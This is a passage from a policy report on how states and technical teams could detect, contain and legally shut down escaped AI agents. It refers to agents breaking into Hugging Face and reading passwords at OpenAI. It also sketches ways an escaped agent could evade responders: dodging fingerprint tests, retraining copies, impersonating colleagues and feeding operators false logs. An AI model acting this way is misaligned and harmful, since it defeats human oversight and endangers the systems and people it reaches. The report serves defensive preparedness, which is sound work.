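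Reports of near misses can wait longer, but near misses should still be recorded. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a common record of what the agent was supposed to do, what it did instead, the evidence, and how people stopped it. Countries could compare such records without agreeing on the same AI laws. The article also recommends separating what investigators observed from their guesses about the agent's intentions.

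### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a channel for warnings of this kind. The idea dates from a 2023 summit. At a meeting in Switzerland the following year, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). US officials revived the plan in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

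That separation has much the same purpose as NASA's role in aviation. If Beijing believed that Washington would use an incident notice to justify further chip restrictions, it would have a reason not to send one.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the channel at their summit in Washington later that week. The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council announced one for AI incidents. Both governments also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, but neither defined an incident.

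Before the summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that the system might carry warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world, and notices that an autonomous system had done something the other side could mistake for an attack. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, also published before the summit, disagree about the threshold for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's break-in to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met Chan's threshold.

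Triolo also notes that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can only pass on warnings it receives. Any delay in getting an engineer's alarm to a ministry would then also delay the warning sent through the channel.

Outside proposals mostly avoid penalties. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends voluntary exchanges of technical information without enforceable commitments. It also recommends using the channel regularly between emergencies so that it works when needed. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modeled on the two countries' military maritime talks. *Incident reporting* likewise calls for voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reports, because the two sides distrust each other.

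A voluntary channel keeps $F$ low but carries no legal penalty for silence. A government might still have a powerful reason to call. In RAND's exercise, participants who believed that China had launched the attack treated it as an act of war. A state whose agent has broken into a rival's power grid would badly want to explain itself before the rival retaliated. This incentive is much weaker when copies are spreading quietly and nobody has traced them, which is when an early warning would help most.

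The governments may also disagree about how much to share. Trump said after the summit that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead, according to the Associated Press' *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). A useful warning could be short, but helping another country recognise an escaped model might mean revealing how the model behaves.

Visible progress since September has been slow. Bessent said on 10 November that the countries were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, no public document specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

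Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of 21 November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was open or that anyone had used it. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

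Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Negotiators can leave export controls out of talks on an incident channel, but an official in Beijing deciding whether to report an escape would still have them in mind.

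## How would technical teams respond together across borders?

A warning sent to a foreign ministry still has to reach someone who can switch off a server. If copies of an agent are running in several countries, people in each country have to act at roughly the same time, and many of them will never have spoken to each other. Nuclear safety officials and computer security teams have dealt with similar problems for decades.

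### The IAEA's emergency centre

The IAEA has separate departments for inspections and accidents. Its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna has kept staff on call day and night since 2005. A country with a leaking reactor reports to the centre through a protected website, by telephone or by fax. The staff check that the message is genuine, pass the details to other governments and ask whether the country wants help.

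Any help follows the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, which the IAEA's members adopted in September 1986 together with the convention on early notification. Under Article 2, a state can ask any other party to the convention for help, directly or through the IAEA, and must specify what it needs. The other state must promptly decide whether it can help, but it is free to refuse. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory. The convention also settles in advance who pays, how both sides protect confidential information, and what legal immunity the visiting team has, each of which could otherwise take lawyers a week to negotiate.

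The centre also keeps a register of national teams, the Response and Assistance Network. About 40 states have listed what they could offer. Some teams can travel, for example to search for a lost radioactive source, while others help from their own countries, such as laboratories that estimate a patient's radiation dose from a blood sample. When a request arrives, the centre looks for a suitable team in the register, and the states involved agree on a written plan before anyone leaves.

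A case in Georgia shows how this kind of help works. In December 2001 three men gathering firewood near the village of Lia found two hot metal objects and slept beside them for warmth. The objects were strontium sources from abandoned Soviet generators. Georgia asked the IAEA for help in January, and foreign specialists helped plan the recovery. In February Georgian workers moved the sources into a shielded container, taking turns of less than a minute to limit their exposure. Hospitals in France and Russia treated the two men with the worst injuries.

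The IAEA rehearses emergency responses with its members at three levels. The simplest exercises test whether each country's contact point answers. Others cover one part of a response, such as asking for assistance. Every three to five years a country hosts a full exercise, most recently in June 2025, when Romania simulated a severe accident at its Cernavodă power station. More than 75 countries took part over 36 hours.

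The centre can't order a state to shut down a reactor or accept a foreign team. This matters less in a nuclear accident, because a government with a burning reactor usually wants to put out the fire. Responders also know where the accident is, whereas an escaped agent may be running on computers in hundreds of places, and some of their owners may not know that anything is wrong.

### Computer emergency teams

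Computer security teams are more used to dealing with many places at once. After the Morris worm of 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Most countries now have a similar national team.

Suppose somebody attacks a German hospital from a rented server in Brazil. The German national team sends the server's address and the time of the attack to its Brazilian counterpart, which contacts the hosting company. The company looks up the customer and suspends the server. All this can happen without anyone giving an order, and often nobody involved could give one. It works because the Brazilian team knows the German one and expects the same favour in return.

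Many teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which was founded in 1990 and has more than 700 members. Existing members must sponsor each new one. FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how far recipients may pass information on. Red information is for the named recipients only, amber is for people in their organisations who need it, green is for the wider security community, and clear is for everyone. The labels have no legal force, but other teams will soon stop sending messages to a team that ignores them.

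Sanctions can break these links. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. An escaped agent could run on servers in a sanctioned country as easily as anywhere else, so an AI agreement should explicitly exempt emergency contacts from trade restrictions.

### The campaign against Conficker

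The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, so it spread mostly among machines whose owners had not installed the update. Infected machines waited for instructions from the worm's unknown creators.

The first two versions of Conficker each calculated 250 new website names every day from the date and tried to contact them for instructions. Its creators could run the same calculation, register one of the names and leave an update there. Security researchers worked out the calculation and began registering the names first. Some initially paid the fees themselves.

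In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, to fight the worm. Its members included security companies, universities, the organisation that coordinates internet names (ICANN), and registries that sell names under endings such as .com, including China's registry. They blocked the domain names the worm used or pointed them at their own servers, where they could count the infected machines that connected.

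The malware's creators released a new version within weeks. It generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries, and was set to start using them on 1 April. The group had less than a month to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and nearly all of them did.

Even a small gap in the block was dangerous. Each infected machine tried 500 of the 50,000 names per day, so any one name had a 1% chance of being on its list:

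$$\frac{500}{50{,}000} = 1\%$$

If a million machines had the new version and the attackers got a single domain name past the block, about 10,000 machines would find it that day. Those machines could then pass the update to others, because the new version let infected computers communicate directly. Registries could not block this direct route, and the attackers used it in April 2009 to install fake security software and a program that sent spam.

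The US Department of Homeland Security later funded a review of the campaign, *Lessons Learned*. In it, members of the working group said their greatest success was keeping the worm's authors from controlling the infected machines, and their greatest failure was not cleaning those machines. The worm switched off automatic updates and blocked access to security companies' websites. The group could not send a removal program through the worm's update system because the worm accepted only files with its authors' digital signature. Breaking into the machines to clean them would have been illegal in many countries.

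That left the owners to clean their machines, and many never noticed the infection. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the campaign. Some countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on the clean-up rate. Internet providers may have seen little reason to bother their customers about a worm that no longer did anything.

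In the terms used for AI, the group largely contained Conficker but never neutralised it. This was tolerable because infected machines mostly sat idle once they were cut off from the worm's creators. A copy of an AI agent, however, may carry on with its task after it loses contact with the others.

Large models would be easier to deal with in this respect, because the servers they need mostly belong to businesses with a support desk and a billing department. Conficker infected many households and offices where nobody was in charge of security, and responders would face the same problem if small models spread through cheap household devices.

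### Contacts at any hour

A response to an AI incident would need advance agreements and drills like the IAEA's and the reach of the campaign against Conficker, and it would have to work faster than either. Conficker's opponents had almost a month before 1 April. If an AI's copies doubled every 12 hours and nothing limited them, their number would grow about a millionfold in ten days.

Technical teams would first need a list of contacts who answer at any hour and can suspend an account without a manager's approval. The list should cover cloud companies, network operators, domain name registries, AI developers and national emergency teams. The contacts also need to be very reliable. If an agent is running at 12 companies and each contact has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that all 12 answer is only 28%. If each company adds a second, equally reliable contact who is independent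 of the first, the chance that someone answers at all 12 rises to 89%.

The people on the list also need a way to tell a genuine request from a false one. A criminal could impersonate a responder to knock a competitor offline, and an agent could do the same to disrupt the response. The IAEA's staff check messages before passing them on, and an AI centre could do so by calling the sender back on a number it already had on file.

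Much of this list already exists in outline. In August 2026 a group of companies published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning that cyberattacks using AI would soon be far more widespread. The signatories include cloud providers, security companies, AI developers, telecoms companies and financial firms, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. Responders would mostly need to call the same kinds of company. But the letter sets out principles for defending against attacks in general, and signing it does not oblige anyone to be on call.

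### Recognising a copy

A cloud company told to search for an escaped model needs to know which signs to look for. It can see some of them without reading its customers' data, such as a new account that suddenly rents many specialised chips, a transfer about the size of the model's weights, or traffic to a server where responders have already found a copy.

None of these signs is conclusive, and escaped copies would be rare among the company's ordinary customers. Suppose the company has 100,000 servers running AI models, of which 20 hold escaped copies. A test that catches 95% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other servers would produce 19 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Suspending every flagged server would cut off about a thousand innocent customers. Running a second, independent test of the same accuracy on the flagged servers would leave about 18 correct alarms and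 10 false ones, few enough for staff to check by hand.

The second test could put a fixed set of questions to the suspected model and compare its answers with those of the developer's own copy. Developers could also prepare for this by training their models to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Jiashu Xu and colleagues found that models trained this way still gave the answer after further training on other data, so a developer could recognise a copy even if somebody had altered the weights.

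Both methods require sending questions to the suspected model, and a cloud company normally has neither the technical means nor the right to do that on a customer's server. The secret prompt also works only while it stays secret, because an agent that learned of it could refuse to answer or retrain its copies. It may be safest for the cloud company to send the model's answers to the developer, which would report whether they match. The developer would then need staff on call as well.

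If the escaped agent ran on an open-weight model, which many customers run lawfully, responders would also have to look for the agent's particular instructions, tools and stolen passwords.

### Evidence and secrets

Once responders find a copy, they should save what is on the machine and share whatever helps other teams find the remaining copies. Those teams most urgently need the network addresses and accounts the agent used, the passwords it stole, the programs it left behind, and the flaw it used to get in. They also need to know what the model is good at. For example, a team visiting a data centre should know if the model is skilled at persuading people.

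A common format for evidence would save time. Computers record time in different zones, for example, and an error of a few hours can make it look as if one copy started another when the opposite happened. Responders also need to note who collected each piece of evidence and how, or a court may reject it.

Developers would be reluctant to hand over much of this. Their logs may contain customers' documents, reveal how they train their models, or show that staff ignored a warning. The weights are the most valuable thing many of these companies own, and each foreign team that received a copy would add another chance of theft. But other teams usually need only answers about the model, which the developer can give without sharing the weights.

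Chatham House, a policy institute in London, wants AI companies to build emergency channels to governments and commit to sharing information that has no implications for national security or competition, such as explainability methods and legal interpretations. This would be useful in normal times, but the commitment would exclude much of the information responders need in an emergency. The institute also suggests anonymous or combined reports where competition hinders sharing. These can reveal a trend, but a company can't use them to suspend an account if they omit the account's name.

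States also have secrets to protect. An intelligence agency may know about the agent only because it has been spying on the network where the agent is running. It may also want to keep the flaw that the agent used secret, so that it can use the flaw in its own operations. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept one Windows flaw secret for more than five years. After hackers stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it, the WannaCry worm of May 2017 used that tool to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals.

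Even close allies withhold access to AI models. For a time in 2026, the US government stopped American companies from giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to the broadcaster CNA. If an emergency involved a model the British team had never seen, the team would start with very little knowledge of that model.

The Traffic Light Protocol offers a partial solution. A developer could mark the secret prompt red and give it to one person at each large cloud company, mark the stolen passwords amber, and publish the flaw once a repair was ready. Information about the flaw would be the hardest to handle, because everybody with the same software needs the repair, but other agents and criminals can use the published repair to find the flaw.

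### Communications the agent cannot read

Responders usually coordinate by email and chat, often on the same network they are trying to protect. An agent that has taken control of the network could read their plans. If any of the passwords that agents read inside OpenAI on 19 July had given access to the responders' chat, the agents could have learned which machines the responders would deal with next.

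The agent could also join the conversation by posing as a trusted colleague. If it falsely announced that the danger was over, it could do more damage than a lost password. A familiar voice on the telephone is no longer good evidence of who is speaking, since AI systems can imitate voices.

The remedies are old-fashioned and mostly cheap. Responders can keep separate phones and laptops that never connect to their employer's network, exchange encryption keys in person, and write telephone numbers on paper. They can require two people in different organisations to confirm any order to stand down. Any AI model they use should run separately from the affected systems and belong to a different family from the escaped model.

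A joint response is harder to keep secret as more organizations join. The campaign against the Conficker worm needed registries in more than 100 countries, so it could hardly have stayed secret. The worm's creators switched to 50,000 domain names soon after the campaign was announced, probably in reaction. An escaped agent could react in minutes. Responders might therefore prepare quietly, tell each company only what it has to do, and suspend all known copies at the same time. But waiting for every company to be ready gives the copies more time to multiply, so this makes sense only when the delay is short.

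### Drills

The IAEA's three levels of exercise would suit AI well. The first exercise would be an unannounced call to everyone on the contact list, which would cost almost nothing and quickly show which numbers were out of date.

The second would be a tabletop exercise in which officials and companies work through a hypothetical escape and find out where they disagree. Chatham House also wants participants to practise what they would tell the public, since rival explanations of a crisis can make cooperation harder afterwards. It gives the dispute over the origins of Covid-19 as an example.

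For the third, organisers could rent servers in several countries and run a harmless program that produces the same kind of traffic as an escaped agent. Teams would have to find and suspend the servers while the organisers timed each step. The cloud companies would have agreed in advance, but the staff on duty would not know the date. After a few rounds, governments would have real figures for the share of copies that responders can remove in a day, to replace the invented ones that any calculation has to use now.

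### What countries have in place

The broadest recent survey of national preparations comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries against 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Countries in the top two tiers for an indicator have "relatively stable arrangements" for it.

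| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing test methods | 14 of 24 |
| Incident response, emergency coordination, recovery and review | About 40%, which works out at 10 of 24 |
| Cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 of 24 |
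| Registering AI systems, auditing activity and detecting anomalies | 6 of 24 |
| Reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment | 5 of 24 |

More of these governments can detect a danger than can respond to one, and even fewer are ready to respond together. Twice as many countries take part in international mechanisms as have stable arrangements for warning each other and holding exercises. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also conclude that cooperation still consists mostly of membership and dialogue. They suggest learning from public health, where the WHO ran a multinational exercise called Polaris II in April 2026 to test how information and staff would move across borders.

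The figures may overstate how prepared the countries are. The indicator for emergency response combines four different abilities, and public documents contain more information about plans than about whether anyone has tried them. The assessment covers AI risks in general, including fraud and false information, so a country could score well without any plan for an escaped agent. It also leaves out military uses. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and that group was better prepared than the others, so the world is probably less ready than this sample. But governments may also have capabilities that they don't publish.

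### Agreements in the drawer

Chatham House argues that governments should write their agreements before a crisis, because officials have no time to negotiate during one. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators. A US-led draft had existed for years, so governments could move relatively quickly once they had the political will.

An AI agreement of this kind would fix its purpose and main duties in advance, and governments could choose additional modules to suit the crisis. Crossing an agreed "red line" would activate particular procedures. An escape of model weights, for instance, could activate the contact list and evidence-sharing rules, while a cyberattack on a power grid might also bring in energy companies. International organisations could prepare procedures within their existing mandates without waiting for a treaty.

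Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries to diagnose the threat and help contain it. The teams would belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, because these institutes already test models together and have agreements with the leading companies. Chatham House recommends starting with countries that already share intelligence, and says a formal international organisation for crises may be possible later.

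This is probably the quickest way to get a working team, since its members could begin with people they know. But the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has focused its joint projects on testing, which is far from emergency response. It would need new legal mandates, night shifts and staff who have handled real break-ins.

An allied team would also have no obvious partner for dealing with copies running in China. Chatham House proposes diplomatic back-channels for such cases and suggests countries such as Singapore, Switzerland or Qatar as neutral places to meet. The Conficker campaign had a Chinese partner from the start, the country's domain registry. Technical staff from rival countries may find it easier to cooperate against a specific program than their governments do to agree on AI policy, especially if the staff have met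 before.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a new international body in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The letter asks organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models with hacking skills to adopt strong barriers immediately, and at first to disconnect those models from the internet. The new body would set standards for safe alternatives that allow more access. Organisations would report failures to the body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

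The signatories use "containment" to mean isolation by these barriers. The agents attacked Hugging Face over the internet, so physically disconnecting the tests would probably have prevented the attack. Disconnecting them would not stop copies already running elsewhere.

The letter also doesn't give the new body any part in responding to an escape. It would have no duty officers or teams, and no authority to ask a cloud company for anything. This is reasonable for a short letter that hundreds of people had to agree on. The register of failures would help responders indirectly by showing them which methods agents have used before, but a report that arrives after the investigation comes too late to help the responders in that incident.

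Other proposals from the same autumn have a similar gap. Canada's AI minister discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts, but it would evaluate models, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. At a conference during the UN General Assembly in September, scientists, lawmakers and civil society groups called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, El Cronista reported. Emergency shutdown is a form of response, but it still requires someone to identify which machines to shut down.

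The scientists' body could take on this work later. Its staff would already know the companies and have seen many failures, much as the IAEA's emergency staff know the world's reactors. But if it also set the standards that regulators used to punish operators, it would need to keep its emergency line separate from that work, or operators might hesitate to call.

### Capacities and gaps

Most of what an international response would need already exists, usually inside a company or national agency that has not agreed to share it. The easiest gaps to close are the contact list, the separate phones and the first drills, which need little money and no treaty. Removing copies from the devices of people who don't answer would still be difficult even with all of these.

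| Capacity | Who has it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts at any hour | National computer emergency teams and the security staff of large companies | One tested list for AI emergencies, with people who may suspend accounts |
| Recognising copies | Developers, for their own models | A shared test that does not reveal the model, and the right to use it on a customer's server |
| Forensic evidence | Operators, victims and cloud companies, which each hold a part | A common format, and agreed limits on who may see and use it |
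| Secure communications | Armed forces, intelligence agencies and some companies | Separate devices and keys that connect private and public responders in different countries |
| Expert teams | AI developers, security companies and AI safety institutes | A register like the IAEA's, with agreed terms for cost, confidentiality and legal protection |
| AI tools for responders | Developers, and anyone able to run a strong open-weight model | Advance permission to use commercial models without the filters that block security work |
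| Removing copies | The owner of each machine, and sometimes the police | A lawful way to clean machines whose owners cannot be reached |
| Joint drills | 7 of the 24 countries assessed have stable arrangements for cross-border warnings and exercises | A regular exercise for an escaped agent that includes both the United States and China |

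## Who could order a shutdown, and what if the host state refuses?

A cloud company can suspend a server within minutes if it trusts the person asking. If it refuses, or wants legal cover before cutting off a customer, someone has to order it to act. Almost all the authority to give that order is national, and governments created most of it to deal with other dangers.

### The European Union and China

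The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act's provision on emergency measures, *Article 93* (European Commission), allows it to request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can enforce the request with the fines described earlier. Asked by a journalist about OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

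These powers apply to products on a market. A recall makes a developer take back a product, but nobody is selling the copy that runs on a hacked machine. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have questioned how far the powers reach when agents leave their test environments. Member states control the police and emergency services that could enter a data centre.

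The procedure may also be slow. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it must do so before demanding that a developer reduce a systemic risk, but not before demanding a recall. The Act also gives developers procedural rights from a 2019 EU regulation, according to the recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). Under that regulation, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

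China has a general system for emergencies, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention. A standards committee then issued advisory guidelines for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

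Zhang and colleagues suggest that, in the response phase, companies suspend access to a dangerous model and computing providers cut off the hardware it needs to spread. The paper does not identify a legal power to compel either step. It concentrates on prevention, which it compares to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

Chinese officials probably have the power to order a shutdown. In emergencies that threaten public order, the Emergency Response Law lets them take control of equipment and of the electricity supply in an area. The Cybersecurity Law lets them restrict network communications in a region with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. It is less clear whether an escaped agent would count as a public order emergency, an industrial accident or something else, and the answer affects which officials take charge.

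China's government has shown it can carry out such measures. After riots in July 2009, it cut most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months. This suggests China could contain an agent at home faster than most countries. It also shows how a government can use the same powers against its own people.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US government has already caused the shutdown of two leading AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Neither model had escaped, but officials were worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards.

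The government did not publish the letter. The letter probably relied on export control law, which lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to China, but never to control who could use an AI model. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic chose to cooperate rather than go to court.

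This was quick because Anthropic controlled both models and obeyed. Neither its control nor its obedience would help with copies on other people's machines. The legal basis is also uncertain, since Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. During an escape, an order with the same terms could even hinder the response. This one covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who might include the people best able to work out what the model was doing.

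Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University, that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the data centre's power quickly enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court could order the data centre to shut down, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere during the proceedings.

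Colgan and colleagues put a power cut last in a series of six escalating responses, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection, switching off the model, closing the data centre, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. They think a power cut would be most useful when a moderately dangerous system is running on known machines and its developer cannot stop it. In a catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Even a lawful order to cut power could fail. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

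Other US powers are narrow or untested. The Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but a court might not accept that an escaped program counts as either. Courts have been more willing to approve small, precise measures. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete hackers' programs from hundreds of private email servers before telling the owners. That is close to what neutralisation would require, but the warrant covered only machines in the United States and came more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaw the hackers used.

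The US Congress is considering clearer shutdown powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a company defying an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November.

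As written, the bill would miss some of the most likely escapes. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that the company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test and involved an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, and copies that doubled every 12 hours could double 30 times in that period.

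Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals more broadly for concentrating on who may decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. They imagine a firm that licenses a model, adapts it for its own cyber business and runs it in a rented data centre. The adapted agent feeds the firm false logs, and the developer has no control over it, so an order to the developer would accomplish nothing.

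The United Kingdom has no statute written for AI emergencies, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would probably cover a severe one. It lets the government make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting supplies of energy, food or money. The regulations can authorise the confiscation of property. Ministers must be satisfied that the emergency is under way or about to happen and that the need for the regulations is urgent. Ten copies of an AI running on rented servers without causing visible harm might not meet that test, although that would be the best time to act. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

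### Acting on another state's territory

If copies are running in a country that cannot or will not stop them, a foreign cyber agency that deleted them remotely without permission would probably breach the host state's sovereignty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the possible excuses for such a breach in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as binding customary law.

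A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that an injured state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. For example, if one state illegally blocks another's ships, the injured state might suspend a trade agreement between them until the blockade ends. Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

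| | Countermeasures | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Must the other state have done wrong? | Yes | No |
| Purpose | To make that state meet its obligations | To avert the danger |
| Main limits | No use of force; proportionate to the injury; normally a demand and notice first | The only way to avert the danger; no serious harm to another state's essential interests |
| Who cannot use it | A state that nobody has wronged | A state that contributed to the danger |
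| Compensation | None for a lawful countermeasure | The acting state may owe it |

A state is responsible only for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaches one of its obligations. In the imagined escape, a private company loses control of an agent, which then rents servers abroad. The host government has done nothing and may not know the agent is there, so nobody can lawfully take countermeasures against it, however much damage the agent's copies do. In the first hours, a state acting without the host's consent could rely only on the plea of necessity.

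A host state that was warned about the copies and refused to act might become responsible for the harm, which would open the way to countermeasures. The basis for this is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, though it did not find that Albania had laid them, and that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Whether this duty applies to computer networks is disputed. The British government said in 2021 that states had not yet established it as a binding rule in cyberspace.

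The same judgment also shows that a responder can act unlawfully even when it removes a real danger. After the explosions, the British navy swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission, and the court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty.

Necessity is also hard to prove. In 1997 the court rejected Hungary's argument that ecological danger had entitled it to abandon a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. The court accepted that the plea existed in law, but found the danger too uncertain and too distant, and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with it. A state that deleted copies remotely before asking the cloud company to suspend them could fail because it, too, had another option. The commission's commentary allows some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger.

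The bar on states that contributed to the danger could be especially awkward for the United States. If an American model escaped after Washington had declined for years to regulate its developer, a host state could argue that the United States had helped cause the emergency. The bar applies only if the contribution was substantial, and lawyers could dispute whether failing to regulate is enough. A country that played no part in the escape would have a stronger legal case but might be less able to act.

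### The oil-spill precedent

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto rocks between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly with about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil. The wreck lay outside British waters, so normally only Liberia, its flag state, had authority over it. After salvage failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The government gave no detailed legal justification, and no state protested. The International Law Commission later cited the case when explaining the doctrine of necessity.

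Governments then agreed on a rule for such cases. A 1969 convention allows a coastal state to take necessary measures on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after a shipping accident. The state should first consult the flag state but does not need its consent, and in extreme urgency it can act without consulting anyone. Its measures must be proportionate and must stop once the danger has passed. If it goes further than was reasonably necessary, it must pay for the excess damage.

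Proportionality under the convention depends on how likely and how severe the damage would be without intervention, how likely the measures are to work, and how much damage they would cause. An AI convention could borrow this test almost unchanged, along with the idea of consulting independent experts from a list agreed in advance.

The precedent is seriously limited because no state owns the high seas, while every server on land is in some state's territory. Governments guard their territory much more closely than their merchant ships. The convention also exempts warships, and states would probably demand the same exemption for military data centres, which would leave secret government projects out of reach. It is still a useful example of states giving up a veto because a danger that starts on one country's ship can ruin another country's coast.

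### What the Security Council could do

The UN Security Council can override a host state's refusal. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can order measures that bind every UN member. The measures listed in the UN Charter include interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", so the Council could order states to block an agent's traffic. It could also authorise force.

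The UN Security Council can declare a threat to international peace and security even when no government caused it, as it did in September 2014 with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. An escaped AI agent could fit the same category, and the Council can meet within hours.

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto an order to shut down copies of the agent on its own territory, just as it can veto sanctions. It may be less inclined to protect another host state if it fears the agent too.

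### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

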